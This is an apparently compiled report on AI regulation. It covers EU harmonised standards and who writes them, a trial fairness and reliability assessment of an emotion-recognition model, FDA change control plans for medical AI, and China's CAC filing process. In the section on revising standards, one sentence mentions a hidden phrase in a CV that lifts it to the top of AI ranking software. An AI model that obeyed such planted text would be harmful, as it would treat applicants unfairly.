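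For the same reason, the manufacturer of the ride-on toy car with automatic braking could not assess its own product. Neither company's duties have begun yet, and if the missing standards arrive before those duties begin, neither may ever need a notified body for its AI. Certification firms therefore have a reason to hesitate before training staff and seeking designation for biometrics, since their customers may soon not need them. If the standards are late again, there could be too few assessors for the providers that need them.

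### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in requiring policies, objectives, competent staff, records and reviews. A table in the draft pairs most of EN 18286's main clauses with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and some passages are nearly or entirely identical, including one on keeping evidence of nonconformities. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore reuse much of its paperwork. However, EN 18286's clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

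That clause reflects the two standards' different purposes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation pursues its own objectives for AI and decides which risks to accept, with legal compliance as one commitment among several. Under EN 18286, the objectives are meant to ensure that the provider continues to meet its legal requirements. The draft defines quality as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". According to the draft, this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes customer expectations. Recruitment software that was fast, convenient and popular with recruiters would still be of poor quality under EN 18286 if it broke the Act's rules on data.

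The two standards also define risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, a risk can concern the organisation itself, so the ranking company could weigh a delayed feature against the harm to applicants when it shipped release 7. EN 18286 uses the Act's definition of risk, which is about harm, and applies it to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission cited these differences in risk and overall purpose as its reasons for judging ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

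An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity with any part of the Act. A provider that applies EN 18286 gets that presumption for the parts of the Act listed in Annex ZA, even without a certificate. An authority can still investigate and find that the provider did not apply the standard properly.

### Fundamental rights in a standards committee

The ranking company's 90 per cent rule sets how much worse its software may treat women before the company has to stop selling it. Although the rule looks like an engineering parameter, many people would expect a parliament or a court to set that limit.

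Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about how Europe makes its AI standards. It argued that because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, the people who write them should work under public rules. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes to be published, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, announced in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

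The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity that depends on industry's technical knowledge. It said companies that provide AI systems could not take part if JTC 21 had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

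The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. It counts people, but influence depends more on who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. The "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, whom the complaint was meant to identify. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the member list there does not show employers.

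The Commission has better arguments. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management. Trade unions and consumer groups also take part, with EU funding. The public can comment during the enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this reading, which may be legally correct, the public gains the right to read a standard only after the best opportunity to influence it has passed.

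The Ombudsman was not satisfied, and in April 2026 she requested a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). On 27 November she called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, as indicated by the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

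JTC 21 has so far avoided deciding the hardest questions. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes an informative, non-binding annex on setting such criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The draft of EN 18286 calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment software, but only in an example attached to a recommendation. This restraint partly answers the worry about unelected experts making policy, but it leaves the decision to the company that wants to sell the software, which has even less claim to decide for the public.

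In February 2026, Bisconti and Galisai proposed general standards on method, with thresholds set sector by sector. This would take that decision away from the company. EN 18286 and prEN 18228 already fit the proposal as general standards. A sector standard for recruitment software might require the paired-CV test and a result of at least 95 per cent. Buyers could then compare products, and an authority could reject one that failed without first arguing about the test.

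The proposal is most convincing where a profession already has a view on how much error is acceptable, as radiologists might for missed bleeds on brain scans. It is harder to defend for discrimination, because a committee on recruitment software would probably attract more vendors and employers than rejected applicants. The objections to JTC 21 would then apply even more strongly. The Commission could instead set such thresholds through common specifications, which it adopts by a legal act and is politically accountable for.

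### How long a revision takes

A threshold in a standard would also be slow to change. EN 18286 reached its enquiry draft in October 2025 and was cited in October 2026, more than three years after the Commission's first request. A revision normally has to go through an enquiry, a vote and the Commission's assessment again, so even a modest correction would probably take around a year to gain legal effect, plus drafting time.

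If researchers discovered a new attack, such as the hidden phrase that lifts any CV to the top, a recruitment standard that did not test for it would still keep its citation, and providers that followed the standard would keep their presumption of conformity. The Commission could restrict or withdraw the citation after a formal objection from Parliament or a member state, but providers would then have no agreed test. EN 18286 is less exposed to this problem because it prescribes procedures. The ranking company could add the new attack to its own tests within days, and its duty to act on emerging risks would require some response.

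The Commission wants to shorten the process. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation on European standardisation that would replace the 2012 one, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that welcomed the proposal. The proposal aims to speed up standards development and give smaller companies a larger role, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026).

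## A trial assessment of a facial emotion recognition system

No harmonised standards yet cover accuracy, data or bias, so a provider that wants to assess its AI system has to find a method elsewhere. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried one such method on a small system that recognises emotions in faces. The system had failed their first assessment. This time they rebuilt it, fixed the problems they found and assessed it again.

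The system comes from *RIOT*, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer that takes the viewer through a riot. The viewer stands in front of a screen while a webcam captures their face at intervals. Software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The original installation, shown in New York in 2018, used the open-source toolkit EmoPy.

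Autischer and colleagues treat the system as high-risk because emotion recognition falls under the biometric category in Annex III of the AI Act. They also note that since February 2025 the Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. An employer therefore could not use this software to monitor its staff's moods, even if it performed well in tests.

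### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The trial assessment used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) presents the catalogue as a guide for both developers and auditors. The German original dates from 2021, three years before the AI Act became law.

The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions. The assessor first rates the "protection requirement" of each one as low, medium or high, according to the damage that a failure could cause. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, rated the installation as follows:

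| Dimension | What the assessor examines | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the system treats some people worse without justification | Medium |
| Autonomy and control | Whether people keep enough control over their decisions and the AI | Medium |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand and trace the results | Low |
| Reliability | Whether the results are correct, even when the input is distorted or unusual | Medium |
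| Safety and security | Whether malfunctions or attacks could cause harm | Low |
| Data protection | How well the system protects personal data and trade secrets | Medium |

An assessor can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if a system's mistakes did no damage, its owner could replace it with a random generator. For fairness, a high rating is meant for systems that decide on matters such as visas, university places or loans.

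None of the installation's ratings is high, although the AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. The catalogue's ratings depend on what could go wrong in a specific use, and the likely harm here is a scene that does not suit the viewer.

For each dimension rated medium or high, the assessor identifies the risks, sets objectives and turns those objectives into criteria, with numerical targets where possible. The catalogue lists suitable metrics but sets no general pass marks, because the right threshold depends on the use. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of machine translation scored from 0 to 100, where one German guide recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

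The developer then supplies evidence, which can be documentation, test reports or descriptions of processes to follow once the system is in use. The assessor may rely on the developer's tests or run independent ones, which give more assurance. The assessor then judges whether the remaining risk in each dimension is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable.

A single unacceptable risk rules out a favourable verdict. A risk that is acceptable but not negligible also rules it out, unless the developer can show that reducing it would conflict with another dimension. For example, a lender might tolerate slightly less accurate credit scores to get a model its experts can understand.

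### From a failed assessment to a better system

In their first attempt, Autischer and colleagues worked mainly from public documents, articles and videos. EmoPy's developers had moved on to other projects. The lead developer answered questions, but nobody was available to fix anything. The researchers did not know which trained model the installation had used, so they assumed it was EmoPy's standard one.

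The researchers examined only reliability and fairness. They found reliability adequate for the installation but wanted better documentation and tests of robustness. The system failed on fairness because nobody had defined which groups might be at a disadvantage or measured how it treated them. They considered the catalogue thorough but slow and sometimes repetitive, and noticed that it contains no instruction to examine the code.

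For the second attempt they rebuilt EmoPy's model so that they could test and change it. The rebuilt model classified 54 per cent of the validation images correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four emotions. But its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, was only 27 per cent. It rated all four emotions as almost equally likely, so the film could not have used these probabilities to separate clear results from doubtful ones. The researchers conclude that testing can reveal problems that do not show up in documents.

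The conclusion is reasonable, but this case is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The rebuilt model has about 1,700 adjustable parameters, whereas the 2025 paper lists about 15,600 for the original, so the original may not have had the same problem.

The researchers then made several changes:

- They replaced the model with a larger one of more than 300,000 parameters.
- They added a third public dataset of faces, for a total of 23,630 images, and halved the number of calm faces so that this category would not dominate.
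- They made altered copies of the images, some darker, blurred or rotated and others with shapes that imitated hair or head coverings.
- They labelled the images by gender, race and age with the help of FairFace, a tool that estimates these characteristics from a photograph.

The improved model gave these results:

| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
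| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Not reported | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 46% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 55% |
| Accuracy on images with other alterations | Not reported | Above 66% |

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the improved model satisfies the catalogue for reliability and fairness.

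### How well the evidence supports the verdict

The new model is probably better, but the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The researchers tested the new model on a different mix of images, including some from the new dataset, and that mix may have been easier or harder.

The rise in confidence is also less reassuring than it looks. The first model was right about twice as often as its confidence suggested. If the later averages come from the same images, the improved model is now overconfident, because it is right 68 per cent of the time but has an average confidence of 79 per cent. Expected calibration error, one of the catalogue's suggested metrics, would detect this by measuring, for instance, whether answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers instead reported average confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly the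 model spreads its probabilities. Both look better when a model becomes more confident, even if its accuracy does not justify it.

The robustness tests used the same kinds of alteration as the training images. They show that the model still works when a shape is drawn across the forehead, but real headscarves vary much more. The fairness results depend on FairFace, which could put people in the wrong group.

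The clearest problem is that the model is wrong more often than right for people aged 70 or over. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and they note that older people are not the installation's main audience. Under the catalogue's rules, the fairness verdict holds only if this risk is negligible, because a shortage of images is not a conflict between dimensions. Treating the risk as negligible is defensible for an art installation, but the researchers accept that other uses would require a solution first.

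They also left out autonomy and data protection for lack of time, although they had rated both as medium. The catalogue requires an assessment of every dimension rated medium or high, so they could not reach an overall verdict on the system.

### Why the result has no legal force

Even a complete assessment would not have satisfied the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity, and it does not replace the Act's own assessment procedures. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) repeats that a catalogue assessment does not lead to an EU declaration of conformity. A provider selling this biometric system would also have to meet the Act's organisational requirements and, until harmonised standards are available, use an outside assessor.

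The work could still save a provider time later, because while improving the model the researchers produced much of the evidence needed for the Act's technical documentation, including accuracy figures for different groups. The assessment also showed how badly the model performed for older people, which the researchers might otherwise never have discovered.

### Choosing what counts as accurate

Autischer and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 60 per cent but did not explain why. The improved model would have failed if the minimum had been 70 per cent. The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy would not have determined which minimum to use.

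Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that meeting this requirement always involves value judgements. An assessor has to choose and balance the metrics, select the test data and set a threshold. Their main example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma.

Suppose that two such models each examine 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas:

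| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Healthy moles wrongly flagged, out of 980 | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy: share of all moles classified correctly | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| Recall: share of melanomas found | 50% | 90% |
| Precision: share of flagged moles that are melanomas | 50% | 23% |

Model A has higher accuracy, and model B has higher recall. Accuracy is a poor guide here because melanomas are rare. A program that labelled every mole healthy would also be 98.0 per cent accurate, but it would miss every melanoma.

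Combining metrics does not avoid the choice. The F1 score, a common combination of precision and recall, is higher for model A (0.50) than for model B (0.37). A more transparent method is to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. Model A misses eight more melanomas and model B raises 50 more false alarms, so model B is better if a missed melanoma is more than 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm (50 divided by 8).

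Most patients would probably put the figure much higher, since a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm usually means worry and another appointment. But some people would object to any fixed exchange rate between lives and doctors' time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting metrics separately and documenting the value judgements behind them, so outsiders can see which errors the provider chose to tolerate.

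The test data matter just as much. With only 20 melanomas in the test, model B's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. The result could also mislead if most photographs came from one type of camera or from people with light skin. Even a test set with the right proportions of women, older people and each ethnic group may include very few older Black women, so the test could miss a serious weakness in how the model performs for them.

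The right threshold depends on what the software replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the software should outperform dermatologists if it takes over their yearly checks of high-risk patients. A lower standard may be enough if the software only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They expect the coming European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave most of these decisions to providers.

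The emotion recognition study involved the same choices. Its accuracy figure gives equal weight to mistaking fear for anger and mistaking fear for surprise. The study reported results separately by gender, race and age, which could hide a poor result for a combination such as older African-American men. It also tested the model on public datasets, not on images from the installation's webcam. An answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label, which does not establish what the person in the picture felt.

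### Later versions and other settings

The 68 per cent figure applies to one version of the model and one collection of images. Retraining the model could raise its overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for a small group. The same version could also be much less useful in another setting. For example, a care home using it to notice when residents are frightened would be relying on a model that is wrong about most people over 70.

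The catalogue requires a developer whose system keeps learning to check new training data for bias, test the system's fairness at intervals it chooses, and justify those intervals. The developer must also watch for outside changes, such as a new law on discrimination. But an assessor can approve the system before launch if these plans look sufficient, so approval may rest partly on checks that nobody has yet carried out. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore want any assessment of a system already in use to establish whether the checks take place and work.

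Forster and colleagues propose automating more of the response to such checks in job-matching software, where small biases can accumulate over repeated recommendations. If a fairness measure crossed a set limit, the software would have to produce new recommendations. It would record smaller deviations and take them into account later. Someone would still have to choose the limits.

The researchers published their code and test results, so another developer could repeat many of the tests on a new version of the emotion recognition model for much less than a full assessment would cost. Besides repeating the tests, the care home would have to collect images of older people and decide how many frightened residents the software can acceptably miss.

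## The US Food and Drug Administration: approving changes to medical AI in advance

A manufacturer of medical AI can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes to a product together with the product itself. The FDA authorises a device in one version, but developers usually want to retrain their models as they collect more data, and applying again for every new version is slow. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) notes that approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year.

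According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after launch, manufacturers generally lock their models once the FDA has authorised them, so the software does not learn from the patients it is used on. Locked software is predictable, but it can become less accurate as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without another application.

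### Classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from I (the lowest) to III. Many class I devices and some in class II need no review before sale. The FDA itself reviews most of the others, whereas the EU leaves this to notified bodies. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* lists three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance** is the most common. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market.
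- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but does not need the strictest review.
- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, not just equivalent to another.

A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter after premarket approval, when almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a further application. Change control plans are for changes that would otherwise require a new clearance or application. The manufacturer only has to record smaller changes or, after premarket approval, mention them in periodic reports.

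### The three parts of a plan

The FDA published guidance on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and replaced it in August 2025 with a new edition under the same title. Both editions recommend that a plan have the same three parts, which the 2024 edition explains in detail. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to convince the FDA's reviewers some other way.

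In the first part, the **description of modifications**, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends listing a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

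The second part, the **modification protocol**, covers four things for each change:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and establish the correct answer for each case. It must keep the test data away from the developers, and the data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, for example a certain amount of new data or a drop in performance.
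- **Performance.** It sets the measures, the statistical tests and the limits for accepting an update. It should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one.
- **Release.** It describes how it will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and, where applicable, restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

Comparing each version with the original is a useful safeguard, because it reveals a decline spread over many small updates.

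The third part is the **impact assessment**, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The draft of the European standard EN 18286 only suggests a similar cumulative assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed a plan for future changes must be.

FDA reviewers can ask the manufacturer to revise any part of the plan. If the manufacturer cannot resolve the reviewers' objections, it can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may still authorise the device without it.

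### What a plan can cover

The changes must be intended to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already serves. The plan cannot change the device's intended use, and it can rarely change the conditions or patients for which the manufacturer recommends the device.

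FDA gives hypothetical examples of updates that a plan covers and others that need a new application:

| Device | Update that follows the plan | Update that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when an intensive care patient becomes unstable | Retraining reduces false alarms without missing significantly more emergencies | The manufacturer wants to advertise that the monitor now predicts instability in advance |
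| Software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining finds more misplaced tubes, and the software works with more X-ray machines | It also looks for collapsed lungs |

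In the first example, the manufacturer discovers the monitor's new ability while retraining it for another purpose. The ability might save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions about the future, so the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising it.

The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers define the range within which the software may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit unrestricted autonomous learning or model replacement.

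### A plan for brain-scan software

Suppose the company whose software flags signs of bleeding on brain scans now sells it in the United States, where software that sorts scans by urgency usually takes the 510(k) route. The only change in the company's plan is that its engineers may retrain the model up to twice a year on new scans from the same types of scanner, and every hospital will get the same version.

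For each update, the company must collect 1,500 new test scans, 500 with a bleed and 1,000 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists decide whether each scan shows a bleed. The company then measures sensitivity (the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags) and specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag).

Because chance affects any test, the plan's limits apply to the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the worst true performance that is still compatible with the result. That figure must be above 92 per cent for sensitivity and above 88 per cent for specificity. The company tests two updates:

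| Version | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 96.0% (93.9%) | 91.0% (89.1%) | Passes |
| Version 3 | 97.0% (95.1%) | 89.0% (86.9%) | Fails |

The company can release version 2 without asking the FDA. It records the tests, updates the instructions with the new figures and tells the hospitals.

Version 3 finds five more bleeds than version 2 but raises 20 more false alarms. Its measured specificity is 89 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be below the 88 per cent limit, so the company must record the failure and keep version 2 in use. Some doctors might accept four extra false alarms for each additional bleed found, but the company's plan does not allow that trade. The company would have to ask the FDA to authorise the new version or different limits.

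The FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault that corrupted the image files. This is reasonable, but a company that kept finding such excuses could retest a weak update until it passed by luck. Reusing the same test scans would make it easier for a weak update to pass, because developers would gradually learn which changes improve results on those scans. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

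Next, the company trains the model to detect skull fractures as well. Although the new function works very well, the company needs a new application because the plan mentions only bleeding. It would probably also need one if it retrained the model as planned but had one radiologist label the test scans instead of the three the protocol requires. If it released such an update anyway, the device would generally become "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek a court order to stop sales or have the devices seized.

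A competitor that later uses the software as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with version 2. Otherwise, updates the FDA never examined could become the benchmark for other companies' products. Version 2 can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### A real update: Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised Fibresolve through the De Novo route in 2024, together with the plan that the update followed. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to version 1 when that information is missing.

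The plan required the new version to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the test had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more in either measure. The researchers, some of them from the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

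| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 passed. It correctly identified three more patients with the disease and three more without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test is therefore good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but only weak evidence that it helped.

The margin of ten points was generous. Version 1 detected only 41 per cent of cases, so a true loss of nearly ten points would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients Version 1 had found. The FDA accepted this margin in advance and the manufacturer could not loosen it after seeing the results, but a manufacturer has good reason to ask for wide margins when it writes the plan.

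Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update. They acknowledge that reusing the original study's patients is not independent validation. Those patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test could not show how well version 2 works with newer scanners or today's patients.

### How performance shifts after development

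Fibresolve also shows how much results can vary between groups of patients. In its developers' validation data, version 1 had a sensitivity of 67 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. Among the 300 patients, who came from two US hospitals, its sensitivity was only 41 per cent. Some of their scans were less detailed than the software is meant for. On the detailed scans alone, sensitivity was 55 per cent, and there were few enough patients that chance could explain the remaining gap. Both versions found only about 12 per cent of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, for whom an early diagnosis might be especially valuable.

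A hospital that relied on the 67 per cent figure could therefore be badly misled, even though nobody had changed the software. A change control plan helps with this only if the manufacturer measures performance in the hospitals that use the device and retrains the software when performance falls.

Recalls are easier to count than gradual declines in performance. *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an American Hospital Association article, summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

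Early recalls may mean that the original tests missed faults, although many of the devices were too new to have been recalled late. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) points out that developers train most medical imaging models only on past data and that few trials follow new patients. The study cannot show whether change control plans make devices safer, because the FDA had authorised very few plans by then.

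Recalls also reveal little about slow deterioration. If the brain-scan software's sensitivity fell from 96 to 90 per cent over three years, each missed bleed might look like an ordinary error. *AEGIS* notes that gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. About 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and the public has no regular performance measurements for most of them.

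### Few manufacturers use plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One reason may be that the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Another may be that manufacturers must do extra work to prepare a plan before they know which updates they will want.

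Some companies want to avoid repeated reviews altogether. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes software for radiologists. The company asked the agency to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product and monitored the new one after launch. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI assists with only about 1 per cent of radiologists' diagnostic work.

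The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that clearance for one device does not show that a manufacturer can develop the next one properly. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when the software got worse. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell whether the software's warning is correct without a biopsy. The FDA recommended change control plans instead. These are a sensible compromise because they let manufacturers make particular changes but not launch new products without review.

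### Secrecy and self-testing

Critics object that outsiders can see too little of the plans. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance an update must achieve, but manufacturers may withhold trade secrets. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the plans reported all four elements they looked for: the changes, the protocol, how users would be notified and the impact assessment. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a less favourable review of 34 devices, gave the public documents an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness and found no mention of continuous monitoring or of the decline in performance that would trigger retraining.

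The FDA answers that its reviewers see the whole plan, and that the manufacturer should update the labelling with each version's performance. This gives a hospital much of what it needs to use the device safely. But the hospital still may not know how far performance could fall before the manufacturer had to act, and independent researchers cannot judge whether the FDA accepted sensible limits. Publishing the limits would reveal little about how a model works, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them.

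A more serious objection is that the manufacturer tests its own updates. Defenders can reply that the manufacturer also runs the tests for its original application, and that an authorised plan prevents it from choosing an easier test after seeing the results. But the FDA examines the test results in an original application before the device goes on sale, while under a plan it examines only the method in advance.

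The FDA's own experience suggests that this matters. In its reply to Harrison.ai, the agency reported that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) application for one type of radiology software. Each hold was due at least partly to problems with the test methods or results, and many of the manufacturers already had clearance for similar software. By reviewing a plan, the FDA can catch a bad method, but not a careless calculation or mislabelled scans two years later. The FDA could reduce this risk by auditing a random sample of updates, or by having an independent laboratory keep test scans that the manufacturer never sees.

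Another criticism is that plans are too rigid. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to introduce such plans in the EU, notes that developers of innovative AI often cannot foresee the changes they will want. This is a real drawback, but the FDA could hardly judge the safety of a change that the developer had not described.

Regulators elsewhere are adopting the idea anyway. An international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for such plans in August 2026 (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The FDA also intends to issue guidance on these plans for medical devices in general, and put it on its priority list for fiscal year 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*).

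Generative AI will be harder to fit into this approach. Sensitivity and specificity work well for software that answers yes or no, but if the brain-scan company added a language model that wrote reports for doctors, its plan would also need limits for omissions, invented findings and misleading wording. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It had received more than 500 by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

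## China: security assessment of generative AI before launch

In China, a company must pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering its own chatbot to the public. The CAC's offices test the chatbot as part of the review. The technical standard behind the review sets fixed pass marks, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act let companies set their own.

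### Who has to file

The security assessment requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies that use generative AI only internally or for research are exempt.

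Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this generally covers all public-facing chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The company that sells applicant-ranking software would not have to file, because its software generates no content for the public. It would have to file if it launched a chatbot that gave careers advice to job seekers.

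Products that run on a model someone else has already filed can go through a lighter procedure called registration. The local CAC office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 products had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months.

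Generative AI providers must separately file their algorithms and label their output. Algorithm filing, which China introduced in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, requires the provider to describe its algorithm to the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. Bit Wise calls the procedure largely a formality. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also had to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but neither indicates that the system was tested.

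### From self-assessment to a filing number

The Guangzhou guide sets out six steps:

1. The company gets a filing form from the CAC's provincial office.
2. It prepares its documents, including its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It assesses its own service, writes a report and sets up test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without.
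4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or the model and tries again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number, which the company must display, or the company has to start the filing again.

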